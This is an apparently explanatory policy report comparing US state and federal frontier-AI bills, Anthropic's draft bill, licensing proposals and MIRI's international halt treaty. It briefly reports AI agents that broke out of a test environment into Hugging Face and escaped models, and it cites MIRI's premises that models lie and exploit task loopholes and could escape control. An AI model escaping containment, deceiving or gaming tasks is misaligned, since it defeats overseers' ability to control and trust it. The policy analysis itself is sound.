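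New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was closer to SB 1047. The version the Legislature passed in June 2025 barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Like SB 1047, it left the developer to judge first whether the risk was unreasonable. Brookings, comparing the bill with SB 53, noted penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

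Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with California's usual 15 days, and added an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The signed act is therefore the same kind of law as SB 53, but somewhat stricter. In both states, the governor signed a frontier AI law only when it did not require a judgment about whether a release was reasonable. This fits Amodei's view of what was politically possible in 2025, although two cases are limited evidence.

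### Who audits, and against what

The strength of an audit requirement depends on who picks the auditor and what the auditor must decide. For example, a company with an empty plan could have passed the audits that legislators cut from SB 53 if the plan was clear.

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as he introduced it in California in 2025, would have let AI developers volunteer for certification in return for a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The Attorney General would have designated the private organisations that certified them, so the bill amounted to licensing evaluators without making audits mandatory. A victim would have lost part of a claim because a private body had certified the company, and developers could have shopped around for the least demanding body. The main protection against such shopping was the state's power to withdraw a designation.

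Illinois went further than California with SB 315. Amodei calls it the strongest law in the country and says Anthropic played a key part in getting it passed. He presents it as a result of the approach that produced California's SB 53, in which a modest first law makes stronger ones possible elsewhere. That supports the case for accepting whatever law can pass, but Congress could undo such state laws before they have much effect.

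The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53. The bill requires "very large frontier developers" to undergo continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation. BillTrack50 describes this tier of developers as depending on revenue and development spending. The verification organisations must be licensed (bill text, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

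The verifier has to judge whether a company keeps its commitments and also, according to King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, whether the company's framework is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk if properly followed. That would rule out a plan to do "essentially nothing", which SB 53 arguably permits. It also revives much of the reasonable-care idea, but a licensed expert makes the first judgment instead of a court. The bill does not prescribe one testing method. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises this because verifiers can compete to improve their methods, and the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves unreliable.

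If a frontier model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce, and no other federal official, could order its developer to suspend or restrict it. The developer could then ask for a fast administrative hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could also appeal to the federal courts in Washington. Violations could cost up to $10 million each per day, and wilful ones would be crimes, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

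In return, states would lose the power to impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, including disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, but would keep their laws on consumer protection and children. Overriding state laws with a federal one is called preemption. A federal standard can be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The FRONTIER Act sets a ceiling for duties concerning catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the Act would override.

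Fathom and King both welcomed the bill, and neither is among the groups that campaigned for SB 1047. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a safety group had complained that an earlier draft did too little against "dangers of advanced AI". The main evidence of Encode's position is its attack on a rival draft from Anthropic. The attack suggests but does not establish that Encode prefers the FRONTIER Act's way of stopping a dangerous model, nor does it show that Encode accepts the bill's preemption clause.

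### The Anthropic draft

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that transparency alone was no longer enough and opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the company's own framework. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework called for mandatory independent testing and for legal authority to block dangerous releases. Anthropic then turned these ideas into a draft bill and circulated it in Congress. Politico published the text on 16 October.

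*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes the draft as 37 pages long and unfinished, with an empty findings section and several possible titles. The draft covers models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and has a revenue test of $500 million. Outside evaluators would assess the models every 180 days. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but need no licence, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

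| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Outside assessment | Compulsory for very large developers | Compulsory, every 180 days |
| Evaluators | Need a licence | Register and certify themselves |
| Stopping a model | Commerce orders it, then the developer can contest the order | Commerce must first persuade a federal court |
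| State rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | Overridden | Overridden |
| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | No separate ban reported | Removed |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This is a serious problem when the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Banning fees tied to the result does not solve it, because an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

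Encode's Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected first to the test a court would have to apply before blocking a model. The court would have to find a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. It would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge who had found such a risk would be unlikely to ignore that harm, but the listed factors would still give the developer's lawyers more to work with than the government's. Even a successful petition would suspend the model for only 45 days at first.

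His other objection was to preemption. Hashim reports that the draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to block a frontier model than it is under existing law. Hashim added that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. He credited the draft, though, with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research.

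### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. Cimino said the company would rewrite the preemption clause to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He still wanted common federal rules on disclosure and incident reporting. He noted that the draft left state negligence law alone and that its risk thresholds came from California law, though he agreed the thresholds probably needed another look.

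He conceded less on the court test. He said the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, and compared the proposed procedure to emergency action on workplace or chemical hazards. The comparison partly undermines his position, because, as Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who had attacked the draft, pointed out, the government can get a temporary court order in a workplace emergency without notifying the employer. Mowshowitz said officials should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards.

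Amodei went further than Cimino. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development. In his December post, he promised that Anthropic would support all five. He also took responsibility for the October draft, admitting that he had not read it and that its preemption language was too broad. He called the draft an early contribution that the company should never have made to look like a complete bill.

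He still defended the use of courts. He argued that agencies that can block a product at will never have to develop a rigorous procedure, and may end up more lenient than agencies that must justify each decision to a judge. This argument has some merit, but court review does not have to come before the agency acts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would also have to justify an order, but only after the model had stopped running.

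Amodei now wants federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum standard. If Anthropic keeps to that position, it will be asking for rules that give states more freedom than the FRONTIER Act does and that could leave SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all in force.

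## Licensing, bans and an international treaty

Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, a company can release a model unless the government finds a reason to stop it. Developer licensing would instead require the company to satisfy a public authority that the model is safe before it can act. The Future of Life Institute wants licensing for highly capable models and a ban on superintelligence. MIRI believes that no country can solve the problem with its own laws, and has drafted a treaty to halt development worldwide.

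### How a licence shifts the burden of proof

The choice of rule matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company tests a new model and cannot tell whether it would help an amateur make a pathogen. Under SB 53, the company summarises the test and releases the model if its own framework allows it. Under SB 1047, it could have released the model if it judged the risk reasonable, and the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that it was not. Under a licensing law, the company has to wait until it can show that the model is safe, and the regulator can block the release without proving the model dangerous.

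Licensing would require AI developers to get permission first, as makers of new medicines already do. In AI proposals, the applicant usually submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This process delays harmless models as well as dangerous ones, so it matters a great deal which models need permission.

### What the Future of Life Institute would license and ban

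Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, gives a detailed answer. Anthony Aguirre heads the institute, which holds the copyright in the essay, so it is good evidence of the institute's thinking. He is most worried about systems that combine three properties. Autonomy means carrying out long tasks without much supervision, generality means handling many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, and intelligence means matching human experts at what the system does best. He calls a system with all three artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The rules in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes* tighten as a system gains more of these properties:

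| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case approved by national authorities, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | Safety case and independent audits, approved by national authorities wherever people can use the model |
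| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan by the developer's national authority | Safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level, plus a kill switch nobody can remove and other safeguards |
| Above 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 per second in use | Banned until states agree to lift the cap | Banned until states agree to lift the cap |

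Aguirre classifies GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, as strong only in generality, so a company could train a similar model without seeking approval. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably have counted as strong in all three properties. In that case, OpenAI would have needed approval for its security plan before training them, and a regulator could have questioned how well the test environment was sealed.

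Developers of AGI would also have to show that it is controllable and aligned with human values. Companies that could not do so would get no licence to release it, so the rule could amount to a ban for years. Aguirre intends this, as the title of *Keep the Future Human*'s chapter *How to not build AGI* indicates. He would also use the chips themselves to enforce the cap on computing power. Large clusters would stop running unless a remote controller regularly renewed their permission. He concedes that better algorithms could force governments to lower the cap, or make computing power a poor measure of danger.

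Aguirre would have legislators start with liability because a new regulator takes time to build. Developers of AGI would be strictly liable for harm, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Ordinary negligence rules would apply instead if a developer showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre does not think liability is enough in the end, and regards regulating AI in advance as the right way to prevent very large-scale harm.

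The institute's public campaign makes a simpler demand. In October 2025 it published a one-sentence call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should be lifted only when there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. This is stricter than licensing because a company cannot meet either condition by filing a good application. The call does not specify who would decide that a consensus existed. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* covered it. The newsletter described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, which praises the coalition but does not amount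 to an endorsement by the center.

### The release controls of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary 30-day government review of certain frontier models before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Aguirre called the order an important step but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

The review did not stay voluntary for long. On 12 June the administration forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models, according to Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). Export controls barred foreign users, and Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off everywhere. The government reportedly acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. It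 lifted the controls on 30 June. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI said this arrangement should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The administration reportedly finished its framework in August and kept it secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) also uses the term "de facto licensing" and points out that outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers or who has seen it.

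Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, who opposes licensing, had warned on the day Trump signed the order that even a voluntary review could favour established companies and give future administrations too much leverage over developers (ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026)). The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that also opposes licensing, explains that officials have this leverage when only the government stands between a company and its revenue, because they can then demand concessions unrelated to safety.

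The events of June support the worry about arbitrary power. Anthropic lost its best products for more than two weeks under a government decision that followed no published safety standard. But the government acted without a licensing law. Just Security, a law and policy journal, had argued that the order could not lawfully create compulsory licensing without a new statute or some existing authority. In Anthropic's case, the administration used export controls. Officials can therefore exercise this power even if no licensing law is passed. A good statute would at least give companies written criteria, deadlines, reasons for decisions and a way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* takes roughly this position, calling the improvised system "the worst version" of licensing while accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

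That reply answers only part of the objection. A standard as loose as "safe" leaves officials room for pretexts, and a year-long appeal is little use to a company whose model will be out of date in six months. Faster decisions may also mean dropping some procedures that protect applicants. A licensing law would make abuse easier to see and challenge, but officials would keep most of their leverage.

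The evidence on whether controls favour incumbents is more mixed. Large companies can afford safety cases and lawyers more easily than small ones, and a regulator may come to depend on them for expertise. But the June controls affected two of the largest developers, and OpenAI did not welcome them as protection from competitors. The vetted organisations that got GPT-5.6 before their rivals benefited more clearly. Secret tests could also help established developers, since a newcomer cannot prepare for a test it has never seen. Aguirre's tiers would spare small firms with weak or narrow systems, but a small firm with a very capable model would face the full cost, because its model could be as dangerous as a large firm's.

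RANE, a risk analysis firm, warned that holding back American models could help Chinese developers overtake American ones. MIRI agrees that restraint by one country achieves little, and concludes that it has to be worldwide.

### Why MIRI thinks domestic rules are not enough

MIRI's staff set out the argument in two papers, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from May, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from November. It has five premises:

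1. Companies may soon build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Once AI can do AI research, the last stretch could take months or a few years.
2. Nobody knows how to give such a system goals compatible with human survival. Engineers do not write a model's goals. Training adjusts billions of numbers that nobody can interpret in detail, and developers still cannot reliably stop existing models from lying or exploiting loopholes in their tasks.
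3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would plausibly cause human extinction, either to stop people from building a rival or as a side effect of something else it wanted. Nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.
4. Even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. Governments already regulate nuclear power strictly to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.
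5. A country that stops alone gains little. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would buy about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A deal between the two countries without global enforcement might buy a couple of years.

If these premises hold, a licensing authority cannot do its job, because it would have to certify something that no one knows how to achieve. Disclosure would tell the public about a danger without removing it. Liability depends on lawsuits after the harm, and an extinction would leave no claimants or courts. MIRI's papers make the point about licensing directly, while the points about disclosure and liability follow from the premises.

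Barnett and Scher compare four futures. In "Light-Touch", private companies keep developing AI with limited government involvement. In a "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI first and to control it worldwide. In "Threat of Sabotage", states slow one another down by threatening to attack rival projects. In their preferred future, states build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop AI development, and then use it to impose a halt.

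| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in here means a lasting bad order, such as a stable global dictatorship. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments. They call Light-Touch "extremely unsafe", partly because companies would race one another and would openly release models that could help terrorists. The paper came out before SB 53 passed, so applying the verdict to that law is an inference, though a transparency-only law leaves a country in much the same position. Barnett and Scher still leave room for disclosure. Their questions about how to improve a Light-Touch world, or find a way out of it, include what governments should be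 able to see inside AI companies.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about control. Someone who expects developers to learn to control AI gradually, over successive generations of models, has good reason to value the published tests and incident reports that SB 53 produces. If MIRI is right, the decisive evidence comes from a system that nobody can switch off. Expert opinion does not settle the matter. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents who had published at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperforms people at everything. That share would be alarming in any industry, but most of these respondents put the chance below 10 percent.

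MIRI and Aguirre disagree less than their preferred policies suggest. A licensing authority that shared MIRI's view on whether superintelligence can be controlled would refuse every application to build it, which amounts to a national ban. Aguirre also wants an international agreement, because companies can move abroad to escape a national ban. Scher and colleagues therefore group his essay with plans to prevent superintelligence rather than with plans to license it.

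### MIRI's draft agreement

Under the November draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries and run its executive council. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would cover a new model trained with as much computation as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. SB 53's disclosure requirements start at 100 times the treaty's limit, and Aguirre's cap is 1,000 times that limit. Scher and colleagues chose low numbers because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms let developers get more from the same computing power each year.

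For the same reason, the draft prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer, including some work on algorithms, and research that would make compliance with the treaty harder to verify. Existing AI systems could stay in use.

Verification starts with chips, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised, expensive ones and few companies can make them. Coalition members would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, intelligence work and inspections, then move them into monitored facilities and track every new one. Monitors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The coalition would police research through interviews, whistleblowers and other methods. This is the weaker half of the plan, because a new algorithm can be written down on paper and doesn't need large amounts of electricity. In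 the United States, a ban on publishing research would also face a First Amendment challenge.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt could last for decades, that the world would forgo benefits from better AI, and that the United States would give up its lead. They also warn that inspections might leak secrets and that some of the new powers could serve authoritarian governments. They admit that the political will does not exist and propose building up to the agreement in stages. In the meantime, the Off Switch would be useful even to governments that doubt MIRI's forecast, since it would let them respond to terrorism or a dangerous arms race.

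### States that stay out

A halt that binds only cautious countries could let reckless ones take the lead. MIRI argues that few states could hold out against the United States and China together. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a project heading for superintelligence.

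This is a fairly good answer for countries that depend on imported chips, at least while so few companies can make them. It is much weaker for the two leaders, China and the United States. If either cheated or withdrew, the remaining members would have to coerce a nuclear power with a large AI industry of its own. The draft therefore lets each verify the other's compliance independently, which would help expose cheating but could not force either to stay.

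*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), co-written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, describes a strategy that requires no agreement between states. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", countries hold back because rivals would sabotage any project that threatened to give its owner a decisive advantage. A government can take part simply because it fears its rivals' power, whether or not it accepts MIRI's view of extinction.

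Barnett and Scher consider their Threat of Sabotage scenario similar to Hendrycks's idea of deterrence, and doubt that it would be stable. Rivals must be able to see and damage one another's projects, so security has to be tight enough to keep out terrorists but loose enough for foreign states to get in. Today's enormous data centres may be visible and vulnerable enough, but projects that needed fewer chips would be easier to hide. A misjudged attack could also start a war. MIRI's own plan also resorts to disrupting projects if sanctions fail, but member countries would have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation. Hendrycks's paper does not show that the center's Action Fund has adopted deterrence as its policy.

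### The new bills and the sponsors of SB 53

American politicians proposed bans in the autumn of 2026. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement would let governments lift a ban, so it does not commit the institute to a permanent one. Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to prohibit self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). By MIRI's reasoning, either bill would bring only a few months' delay unless other countries did the same.

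In California, Newsom's position has changed considerably since his 2024 veto. On 18 November he released recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing during training and deployment, emergency shutdown orders and limits on AI systems that design their successors (Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026)).

State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill's sponsors are Encode, the Secure AI Project and Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had sued OpenAI in November over the escaped models. The bill would cap the share of computing power that the leading developers spend on self-improving AI, and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others.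 The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Developers would publish monthly reports, which independent evaluators would verify. Leonie Kessler, a policy director at the Secure AI Project, called the bill one of the strongest AI safety measures in the country.

The same day, KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described a package that would temporarily ban self-improving AI, set safety standards and ensure there are emergency shutdown plans. A moratorium is stricter than Becker's cap, so the package may be separate legislation. The two groups' sponsorship of Becker's bill is therefore not evidence that they support the package.

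Encode and the Secure AI Project go well beyond SB 53 in supporting Becker's bill, which would restrict what companies do as well as what they publish. The bill would not create developer licensing, since a company that stayed within the limits would not have to prove its model safe to get permission. Nathan Calvin's attack on Anthropic's draft concerned the power to stop a dangerous model, which is different from approving every model in advance. Neither position amounts to endorsing or rejecting licensing or a halt agreement, and nor does Economic Security California Action's co-sponsorship of SB 53.
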